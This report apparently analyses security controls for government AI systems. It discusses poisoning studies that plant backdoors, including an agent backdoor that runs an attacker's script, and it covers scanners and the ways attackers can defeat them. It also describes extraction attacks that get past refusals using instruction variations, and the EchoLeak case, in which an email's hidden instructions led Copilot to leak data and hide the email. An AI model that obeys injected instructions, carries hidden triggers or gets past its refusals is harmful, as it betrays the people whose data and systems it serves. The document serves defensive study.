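NSA's information sheets are advisory. In its 2024 sheet on deployment, NSA asks organizations to "consider" the practices and adapt them to their own uses, and says they may not apply everywhere. An assessor therefore cannot record a deficiency just because a program ignored the sheet.

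CNSS instructions, by contrast, bind agencies that operate national security systems. National Security Memorandum 8, which President Biden signed in January 2022, also lets NSA's director issue binding directives for these systems, ordering agencies to act against known or suspected threats and vulnerabilities. CISA has a similar power over civilian agencies. NSA and CISA co-wrote the guidance on agents, but that information sheet is not a directive.

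Advice can still affect how people judge a decision afterwards. If someone stole the helicopter model's weights because a single administrator could copy them, the authorizing official would have to explain why the unit had no two-person control two years after NSA publicly recommended it. The National Law Review expects the October incident practices to become a benchmark for whether an organization designed and deployed AI reasonably, even though they are voluntary and expressly not compliance guidance.

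### How advice becomes a requirement

The sheets do not describe any system whose security plan, authorizing official or contract made their recommendations mandatory. Agencies rarely publish security plans for national security systems, so outsiders often would not see such a requirement. But the ordinary authorization process offers several ways to create one.

A program can put the recommendation in its security plan. The helicopter unit could add AC-3(2) by tailoring, specify that it covers copying or replacing model weights, and cite the 2024 sheet as the reason. The assessor could then ask an administrator to try copying the weights without a second person, and record a deficiency if the attempt succeeded. The assessor would have nothing definite to test if the plan said only that the unit "follows NSA guidance."

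An authorizing official can also make a recommendation a condition of authorization. This could help with retraining, which NIST's outline and the Pentagon's guide both leave partly open. In its 2025 sheet on data, NSA says verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback is introduced into a model. The official could bar the permit office from using a retrained classifier until it has passed the same tests as the original. Then it would not matter whether monthly retraining counted as a "significant" change. The official would still have to set the passing score, because NSA says only that results should be "within acceptable limits" before an updated model goes back into use.

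When an outside company supplies the model, the agency usually needs a contract clause. The 2024 sheet recommends that organizations require the system's main developer to provide a threat model. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the March 2026 guide should also inform what buyers ask and require of vendors. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies suggest terms that include audit rights and limits on using the customer's data for training. The agency should settle these terms before it signs, since a supplier may charge for adding them later or refuse.

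The wording of the clause matters as much as it does in a security plan. A clause that merely required the supplier to follow the sheets would have the same weakness as NIST's suggestions to "consider" a measure. Requiring a file format that contains only weights would be much easier to enforce, because the agency could check the file on delivery. A certificate about training data would be harder to check, since the supplier may never let the agency see the data.

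## Poisoned training data and models of unknown origin

An agency that buys a language model usually cannot inspect its training data, and the vendor may not know that data well either. Kressel and colleagues warn that vendors train commercial language models on huge, ill-defined datasets and do little to characterize the contents. The danger depends partly on how much of a dataset an attacker has to control. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the dataset. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute released this joint study in October 2025. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an impractical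 amount of text.

### Seventy-two models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

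Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish.

To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They used perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

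exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The poisoned share of its training set was therefore

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

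This is about one token in 620,000. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data, a share roughly 22 times larger, but the attack worked no better.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. An agency therefore cannot rely on adding clean data to offset a few poisoned examples.

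The study has important limits. The backdoors made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but not a serious harm. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. The largest model was far smaller than frontier models. The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, not by how many documents they could write.

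### From web comments to a working backdoor

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text posted in website comments would end up in training data. The study simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comment sections, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 percent.

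At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, which is well within the reach of automated posting. Online advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers collect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. All the later training data was clean. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

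One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic." The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts with such a path. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, it did so on 10.5 percent of prompts. Both triggers worked more often on larger models. The ordinary trigger is worse for a defender because the user supplies it. In the permit office, the equivalent might be the name of a shared folder.

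These results do not show that 250 documents can plant such a backdoor. In a single run with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned documents to 2,500, and the agent ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text therefore had a much weaker effect when the behavior was more complex and the model was then trained on clean data.

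Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They poisoned models to favor one company over another without needing a trigger, and larger models kept less of this bias after fine-tuning. The two studies tested different behaviors with different training methods, so neither trend can safely be used to predict what a frontier model would retain.

### A maintenance model and five controls

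Agencies also train much smaller models of their own, such as the helicopter unit's, which fits NIST's predictive-maintenance workflow. The figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to a model that learns from sensor readings, but the same kind of attack is possible.

Suppose a mechanic at a contractor's depot repairs gearboxes that show a certain vibration pattern, but reports each time that he found no fault. When the unit retrains the model on these reports, the model learns to treat the pattern as harmless. The table compares this attack with two others and shows which attacks each of five relevant controls would detect.

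| Control | Intruder edits stored records | Someone swaps a model file in transit | Depot files false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Yes, if the unit hashed the records first | Yes, if the supplier's hash arrived separately | No |
| SR-4, provenance | Unlikely | Possibly, through a gap in the chain of custody | No, but it helps trace the records later |
| SR-11, authenticity | No | Yes, if the checks cover model files | No |
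| SA-11, developer testing | Only if the tests include affected cases | Only if the tests include affected cases | Only if the tests include the pattern and its true diagnosis |
| CM-3, change control | Only if someone compares the records with approved changes | Only if someone compares the file with the approved version | Only if a reviewer questions the reports or their effect |

SI-7 usually relies on a hash, a digital fingerprint that could expose the disgruntled technician's changes. If the unit stores the hash H(D) of a file D and an intruder later changes the file to D′, then H(D′) ≠ H(D) and the next check raises an alarm.

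With the false reports, the unit received D′ from the start. It computed and stored H(D′), so every later check will compare H(D′) with itself and pass. If the depot also signs the file, the signature will correctly confirm that the file came from the depot. A hash or signature shows that data has not changed since someone hashed or signed it, but not that the data was harmless at that time.

Under SR-4, the unit would record where each batch of data came from and who handled it. This record would be accurate and would raise no suspicion. But if investigators later caught the mechanic, the unit could use it to find and remove every report from his depot, then retrain. Without it, the unit might have to discard the whole dataset.

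SR-11 is meant to keep counterfeit components out of a system. It applies to a chip with a forged label, and could apply to a fake model published under a well-known supplier's name. But the depot's reports are authentic documents with false contents, so an anti-counterfeit check would not detect the problem.

SA-11 looks more promising because it covers testing of behavior. The difficulty is choosing the test cases. If the pattern that activates a backdoor appears in one reading in 100,000, the probability that 10,000 randomly chosen readings contain no example is

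(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

Even if one example did appear, it would add only one error to the total. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with language models. On general benchmarks, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent, so an assessor looking at ordinary test results would have had no reason to prefer the clean model. If the helicopter unit's test cases also come from the depot, the model's wrong answer would match the wrong answer in the test and be marked correct.

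CM-3 could catch the attack if the unit treats new training data as a change that needs approval. NIST's draft discussion of CM-2 supports this by including data and pipeline configurations in the baseline configuration. The new records alone would look like a routine batch from a familiar depot, so the reviewer could also run the old and new models on the same recent readings and check where they disagree. If the old model flagged a dozen gearboxes with the vibration pattern and the new one flags none, someone should open one of those gearboxes to inspect it. This comparison needs an earlier model that has not been poisoned, and it would miss a trigger that does not occur in the recent readings.

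Opening the gearbox matters more than any of the five controls because it checks whether the label is true. The unit could have its own mechanics reinspect a random sample of the parts the depot reports as sound.

NIST has not yet explained how most of these controls apply to poisoning. It has only listed CM-3, SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11 as candidates for its predictive overlay. For SA-11(2), an enhancement of SA-11, it has drafted text asking developers to track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools. In its draft for SA-15(1), NIST suggests setting acceptable levels of trust in the training data but does not say how to measure trust.

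### Downloaded models

An agency that downloads a model faces two dangers, both often called "backdoors." One is ordinary malicious code in the model file. The other is harmful behavior that the model learned in training, which exists only in the weights.

Some model file formats can store code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call other functions as the file loads. An attacker can use them to open a network connection or start a program. A scanner can read the instructions without running them and flag calls to functions that loading a model doesn't require. Scanners can miss disguised code, so the weights-only formats that the March 2026 supply-chain guide recommends are a stronger defense.

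None of this helps against a backdoor in the weights, because no single instruction makes the model respond to the trigger. Converting the file to a safer format preserves the backdoor along with everything else the model has learned. NIST's draft for SI-3(8) cites model poisoning, but the safeguard it describes is checking incoming data for system commands, much as a program would check for a database attack. That check could find malicious code but not altered weights.

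To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The agency recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. It must get that key from a source it trusts, because an impostor can sign a model too. A bill of materials, by contrast, describes what went into the product. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets as well as software.

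| Document | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Hashes of the files and the signer's key | How the signer trained or tested the model |
| Software bill of materials | Libraries, versions and suppliers | Training data and learned behavior |
| AI bill of materials | The parent model, named datasets and their sources, as well as software | Whether the datasets contain poison, and anything the supplier does not know or disclose |

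An AI bill of materials can list web data correctly and still give very little information about it. According to Graf and colleagues, pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 97 percent of the documents in one large open training set and all of those in two others. A bill that lists one of these sets would be the same whether or not someone had added 250 poisoned documents to the crawl.

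When someone discovers a poisoned dataset, an agency with accurate bills of materials can search them for every model that used it, including models fine-tuned from an affected parent. DoD also wants documents on the origins and reliability of data. Such records can support an investigation or a decision not to buy, but they are not evidence that a model is clean.

### Searching a model for backdoors

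Researchers have made progress on finding backdoors in a finished model. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a suspect model generate text without a prompt, because the model may repeat parts of the poisoned data it memorized. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

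This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13. The tested models also had at most 14 billion parameters. Detection was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, where the output varies.

The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated passages was related to the backdoor. A score based on comparison with a second model made that passage stand out, but an agency with a single downloaded file may not have a suitable model for comparison.

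*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small language models. Khilar also reports ways to defeat the method. In eight models trained with a penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scans. An improved scan might therefore recover it, but attackers might then find a way to hide it from that scan too.

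An agency can reasonably use such scanners, and a positive finding should delay deployment. A negative finding is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, especially if the model is large and comes from a capable attacker who knows which scanners the agency uses. Backdoors are also difficult to remove. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes effective removal from deployed models as an unsolved problem. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialized form of training that reduced backdoors in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

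### Data the agency owns

One reply is that many federal models are not trained on data from the open web. If the helicopter unit trains its model only on its own sensor readings and repair reports, a stranger cannot poison it by posting comments on websites. The unit also knows who can write to the records, so AC-6 and two-person approval of changes can help. This is a strong argument for small predictive models.

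A small dataset is also much easier to check. Suppose 250 of the unit's 5,000 reports are false. A random sample of 59 reports would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false report. To have the same chance with the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, a reviewer would have to sample almost 1.9 million documents, if clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. Both figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes poison on sight. Pages of gibberish would be easy to recognize, but a false repair report looks like a true one until someone inspects the part.

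An agency may own data that other people wrote, and some of those people may have been dishonest. The permit office owns ten years of applications written by applicants, including the fraud ring. Signing each new version of the data, as NSA recommends, would leave the ring's applications in it exactly as submitted.

The argument is weakest for language models, because an agency that fine-tunes one on its own documents still starts from a supplier's model. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on clean data after training them on poisoned data, and the backdoor survived. Filtering the original data is the supplier's job, and it is hard when the poison reads like ordinary technical prose. Another defense is to have a model rewrite the training text before use. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the less natural kinds of poison but left about two-thirds of the claims meant to change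 a model's beliefs.

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent does. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command before it can do harm. The agency can run it in an isolated environment with few privileges, allow only approved commands, and require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures correspond to controls such as AC-6 and CM-7, and they work even if nobody finds the backdoor. They would not help the helicopter unit, because its model does harm by not flagging a failing gearbox.

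## Models trained on classified or sensitive data

A model trained on sensitive data may disclose it to people who are not authorized to see it. Suppose a defense intelligence office fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 reports, of which 19,000 are Secret and 1,000 are Top Secret, so that staff can ask questions instead of searching the archive. All 400 staff members have Secret clearance and can use the model, but only 60 have Top Secret clearance.

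An archive blocks an analyst with only Secret clearance from opening a Top Secret report. A model trained on that report has no equivalent check, because it uses the same weights to answer every user.

### What each attack would reveal

With membership inference, the analyst could test whether a purported Top Secret report circulating online is genuine. If the model predicts the report's wording unusually well, the office probably trained the model on it, which would confirm the leak. The simplest version of the attack requires the probability that the model assigns to each word. A chat window doesn't normally show these probabilities, so the analyst would have to rely on rougher signs, such as whether the model can finish a sentence from the report.

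Inversion would show what a group of reports has in common. It is best suited to a classifier. If the office also trained a model to label reports by type of source, an attacker could search for the text that scores highest for "human source." The result might show that reports from human sources usually concern one particular ministry.

Training-data extraction is the most damaging of the three because it returns real passages, which could include a source's name. Intelligence reports often follow a template, so an insider could easily write a plausible opening and ask the model to continue. A successful extraction also shows that the passage was in the training data.

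In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model rather than recover the reports it was trained on. A substitute trained on the model's answers may pick up secrets that appeared in those answers, but it won't contain a passage that the original never revealed.

An attacker may also be able to recover some of the parameters themselves. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies an internal vector h, which has d numbers, by a matrix W to get a score for every word in its vocabulary:

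z = Wh

Every score vector z is a combination of at most d basis vectors, where d is the model's width and is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. An attacker who collects enough score vectors can count the basis vectors to find d and can also recover the layer W, up to a change of coordinates. Researchers used this method to recover the width and one layer of commercial models, a result that Vassilev and colleagues cite. The layer alone would not disclose any report, and an interface that returns only text makes the method much harder. Stealing the whole weights file is far worse, because the thief can then run every other attack in private and without limit.

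### How much text a model gives back

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured how much training data an attacker could recover without having seen it. They prompted nine open models with short fragments of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the training sets for verbatim matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16 and 1.44 percent of the output was memorized text.

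Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200. The model had at first seemed to reveal almost none of its training data. When they asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem," forever, it eventually stopped repeating the word and began to output training data at 150 times its normal rate. The training that made the model behave like an assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The attack worked only on that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

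More recent experiments have recovered whole books. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short piece of the text. The model's weights were public, so the researchers could control exactly how it chose each word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract books from four commercial models, which they could access only by sending prompts.

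They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue verbatim. If it refused, they tried up to 10,000 random variations of the instruction, changing its capitalization, word order and spelling. Once the model reproduced at least 60 percent of the expected continuation in one unbroken run, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying more text from the book. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

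| Model | Variations needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they are not a ranking of the models by risk. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized. Most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems in December, though newer models may behave differently.

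It is unclear what these results imply for the intelligence office. A report may appear only once in the office's archive, so a model is less likely to memorize it than a famous book that appears many times in web data. But reports quote one another, and developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times, both of which make memorization more likely. The office would have to test its own model to find out how much it memorized.

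It would also need a stricter measure of success. Ahmed and colleagues counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, to be sure that they were seeing memorized text. That is sensible for a study of copyright, but a source's name and home town take up fewer than ten words, so a model could score zero on this measure and still expose the source.

### The classification of the weights

Kressel and colleagues distinguish between models that change when exposed to sensitive information and models that don't. They are certain that exposure alone cannot cause a leak if the model runs locally and stays the same. That certainty applies only to the model's weights, because the system can still keep sensitive prompts and answers in its logs. If the model changes by any process, they write, "we must assume that information is now part of the model," and the agency must treat the model as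 sensitive.

The rule is based on the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal account of military computer security from the 1970s. Its two best-known requirements are that nobody may read information above their clearance, and that a process handling information at one level may not write it to a lower one. Together they keep information from moving to a lower level. The office's training process reads Top Secret reports and writes the weights, so the weights must be Top Secret too. An analyst who questions the model is reading from it, so only the 60 people with Top Secret clearance may use it.

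If the reports also belong to restricted compartments, such as one for each sensitive program, users need access to all the compartments. The collection may need a higher classification than any single report, because a model can combine details that are harmless separately. DoD wants data security plans to address this aggregation risk and data scientists to discuss it with data owners and classification authorities. It also recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization to decide whether the system's categorization should change.

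The rule complicates software development. Teams usually write and test code in a less protected environment and then move it to a more protected one. Kressel and colleagues point out that this is the direction information may flow. If the office's model starts giving wrong answers, the office cannot send the fine-tuned weights back for debugging to uncleared developers, who would have to reproduce the fault with invented reports.

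Storage controls have to cover every copy of the model, including backups, versions saved during training and compressed versions for smaller computers. Fine-tuning sometimes produces a small separate file of changes to the original model. This file carries the same classification as the fine-tuned model because it contains what the model learned from the fine-tuning data. A second model trained on the first one's answers may also contain secrets.

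For disposal, DoD says to account for the model's data, weights, test results, containers and web applications. Test results are easy to forget, but a record of successful extraction tests may contain the passages the office wants to protect. In the cloud, organizations destroy stored data by destroying its encryption keys. This works only for copies encrypted with those keys, so an administrator's unencrypted copy would survive.

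The rule is the right default, though it may seem too strict. If the office fine-tuned a model on a single Top Secret paragraph, the whole model would become Top Secret, even if nobody could ever extract the paragraph. Kressel and colleagues give no threshold below which a model stays unclassified and no procedure for lowering its classification. But a failed extraction shows only that one attack did not work, and the 2023 results show how misleading such a failure can be. Nobody can confirm that a model contains no secrets by reading its weights file, the way a person with the right authority can review a single answer before releasing it at a lower level.

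### Permissions in retrieval and in weights

The office could avoid most of this through retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and gives it reports only when someone asks a question. The system searches the archive for relevant reports, removes any that the user may not open, and gives the rest to the model with the question. An analyst with Secret clearance gets an answer based only on Secret reports. Another user may get a different answer from the same model because the system supplied different reports.

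Retrieval preserves permissions because each report remains a separate object with its own label. In fine-tuning, each report slightly changes many parameters, which thousands of other reports also change. No group of parameters belongs to one report, so the system cannot attach the report's permissions to any part of the model.

The office might instead tell the fine-tuned model each user's clearance and train it to refuse questions above that level. But the secrets would remain in the weights, and refusal is a learned behavior that can be fragile. In the books experiment, random changes to an instruction were enough to get past the refusals of two commercial models.

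| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reports are | In the archive, with their labels | Spread through the weights |
| When the system can check permission | At every question, for every report | Only when someone opens the model |
| Removing a report | Delete it from the archive and search index | Retrain from a version that never saw it |
| A change in someone's clearance | Takes effect at the next question | Can only grant or remove access to the whole model |
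| What it does best | Quoting and citing particular reports | Learning style, vocabulary and common patterns |

Retrieval works only if the search returns only documents the user is permitted to see. If the search runs under an account that can open everything, as the permit office's summarizer did, an analyst with Secret clearance may get Top Secret passages even without an attack. The same can happen if the system saves an answer for one user and reuses it for another. The search index also needs protection, because it often holds extracts or numerical representations of the reports. A hidden instruction in a retrieved document may also make the model send other documents to an outsider.

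As a compromise, the office could fine-tune one model for each level, the first on the 19,000 Secret reports and the second on all 20,000. This obeys Bell-LaPadula, since people with higher clearance may read lower material. It becomes impractical if access also depends on many compartments, because ten compartments have 1,024 possible combinations, each of which might need its own model.

For this office, the best design is probably to fine-tune on the Secret reports, if the model needs to learn their style, and to retrieve the Top Secret ones. The fine-tuned model would be classified Secret, a level for which every user is cleared. The office would still have to exclude from the training data any Secret reports that only some staff have a reason to see.

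### What differential privacy guarantees

If the office still wants one model trained on everything, differential privacy could limit what an attacker learns about any single report. During training, developers cap how much each report can change the weights in one step and add random noise to the combined change.

Formally, a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

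Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D could be all 20,000 reports and D′ the same collection with one report removed. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the e^ε bound fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of models that lead an attacker to declare the report a member. If the report was in the training data, the attacker declares it one with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the attacker wrongly does so with probability Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

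TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every possible attack, including one by somebody who has the complete weights.

Suppose the attacker accepts a 1 percent false-positive rate and δ is negligible. With ε = 1, the true-positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 1 percent, or about 2.7 percent, so the attacker would miss at least 97 of every 100 reports that were in the training data. With ε = 2, the cap is 7.4 percent. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981 percent, which is no limit. Applying the definition in the opposite direction lowers that cap only to 99.97 percent.

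The same inequality applies to extraction. Suppose one report contains a four-digit code, which a model that never saw the report would guess correctly once in 10,000 attempts. After training with ε = 1, the model can give the right code at most 2.7 times in 10,000. With ε = 8, the limit rises to almost 30 percent. A long passage is much harder to guess. Even ε = 8, though useless against membership inference, therefore makes it very unlikely that the model will reproduce a 50-token passage from one report, provided that δ is tiny and no other report repeats the passage.

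These guarantees depend on what counts as a record. If ten reports concern the same source and the office treats each as a separate record with ε = 1, the guarantee for all ten together has ε = 10. The office could treat everything about one source as a single record, but it would then need more noise.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect secrets that many reports share. If all 1,000 Top Secret reports concern one country's submarines, the model may learn and reveal the interest in those submarines even when each individual report is protected. The office therefore couldn't rely on a small ε alone to justify giving the model to staff with Secret clearance.

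Part of the loss of accuracy follows from the definition. The limit on the four-digit code applies to an honest, fully cleared analyst as much as to an attacker. A model with strong differential privacy cannot reliably state a fact that appears in only one report, which is often what staff want to know. It can still learn the style of the reports and patterns across hundreds of them. Noise also distorts results more in a small collection. The same amount of noise distorts an average over 2,000 reports ten times as much as an average over 20,000. Differential privacy is therefore more suitable for learning general patterns than for answering questions about particular reports, for which retrieval is better.

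### Five safeguards against the four attacks

The table gives rough judgments of how well five safeguards would protect the office's model if it were trained on all 20,000 reports. The attacker in each case is a staff member who can query the model.

| Safeguard | Membership inference | Inversion | Training-data extraction | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, with use limited to the 60 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
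| SC-28 | None | None | None | None |
| SC-7(10) | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| SI-19(6), extended to training with ε = 1 | Strong | Weak | Strong for a single report | None |
| Query limits | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |

AC-3 (access enforcement) is the most useful of the five because it can keep uncleared staff away from the model. The remaining 60 users could already read in the archive almost everything that the three attacks on the data would reveal, except reports they have no need to see. They could still copy the model. AC-3 is in every NIST baseline, but it is easy to assess badly. An assessor might confirm that the archive blocks an uncleared analyst from opening a Top Secret report, but never check whether the same analyst can question a model trained on it.

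AC-3(3), the mandatory access control enhancement, is closer to Bell-LaPadula because it keeps users from passing on information at their own discretion. None of NIST's baselines include it. DoD lists AC-3(4), which allows that discretion, but not AC-3(3). A program that adopted only AC-3(4) could miss the rule that matters most for its model weights.

SC-28 protects stored information, such as by encrypting it. It gets "None" throughout the table only because all four attacks there go through the running model, whose weights are already decrypted. It may be the only effective protection against someone who steals a backup. SC-28 is in the moderate and high baselines, and Kressel and colleagues list it for all four elements of an AI system. The office should check that it covers the weights as well as the original reports.

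Under SC-7(10), on exfiltration, the office could use a filter that blocks answers matching long passages of the reports, but it would miss a paraphrase. Short answers could also get past it, since Ahmed and colleagues found that limiting the length of each response helped them evade the companies' output filters.

The control's requirement to test for exfiltration is more promising. Before training, the office could add 100 invented reports, each containing a unique made-up name, and afterwards try to extract the names. If it recovered none, it could be about 95 percent confident that the same attack would succeed on fewer than 3 percent of similar reports, though a different attack might do better. NIST suggests that tests also look for seeding, in which an attacker inserts data so that the model reveals more than it otherwise would. But NIST's draft is for predictive AI and cites no identifier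 for extraction from generative models.

SI-19(6), NIST's enhancement on differential privacy, fits this case poorly. It deals with personal information and requires adding noise to the results of calculations before they are reported. A report on submarine movements may contain no personal information, and the noise here has to be added during training. The office could extend the control by tailoring it, but would also have to choose ε and δ, define what counts as a record, and justify all three choices to the authorizing official. Kressel and colleagues and DoD both omit the enhancement from their lists.

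Query limits slow down attacks that need many queries. Kressel and colleagues list the closest control, AC-23, for the disclosure of sensitive information but not for model theft, where it would help more. If the office allowed each user 100 queries a day, the 258 variations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet required would take three days, and the 5,179 for GPT-4.1 would take 52. A patient insider could wait that long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 required no variations. Nasr and colleagues also found that the amount of memorized text they recovered kept growing almost in proportion to the text they generated, so a limit reduces the total loss, though it does little to protect a source whose name is in the first answer.

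## Prompt injection and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant that looks up documents can leak them even if its model was not trained on them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail and files, and works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, showed Microsoft that an outsider could obtain an organization's confidential text by sending an employee an email, even if the employee clicked on nothing.

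### How the data could get out

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, attributes EchoLeak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. It could read any mail or file that the employee using it could. When the employee asked a question, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant messages, and the results could include the attacker's email. Displaying Copilot's answer could then make the employee's program contact an outside server and pass on confidential text. Microsoft had filters for injected instructions and for links, but the attack got past both.

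Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. CISA recorded the same finding three days after the advisory.

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Microsoft and NIST both assumed that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user. Only Microsoft judged that the harm extends beyond Copilot to other systems and that the attacker could also alter data.

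Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability. EchoLeak was new mainly because the user did not have to click, since Willison had already seen similar thefts demonstrated in a dozen products.

### A deputy with valid permissions

Ordinary access controls were unlikely to detect the attack because each step was permitted. Copilot opened files that the employee it was acting for had permission to read, then wrote an answer, as it was designed to do. The outgoing request went through a Microsoft service on the list of approved addresses. No single check tested whether an outsider's email had caused Copilot to combine these steps.

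Security specialists call this a confused deputy. A program with high privileges (the deputy) acts on a request from someone with fewer privileges, who gets something they could not have obtained directly. The attacker in EchoLeak had no account and could not query Copilot, but could influence a program that had an employee's access.

Reddy and Gujral match the stages of the attack to controls in SP 800-53.

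| Stage | Controls listed |
|---|---|
| An outside email brings in hidden instructions | SI-4, SI-8, SI-10 |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question | AC-6 |
| The answer can send data to an outside server | AC-4, SC-7, SC-7(3), SI-4 |
| Copilot follows an instruction not to mention the email | AU-3, AU-6, AU-12 |

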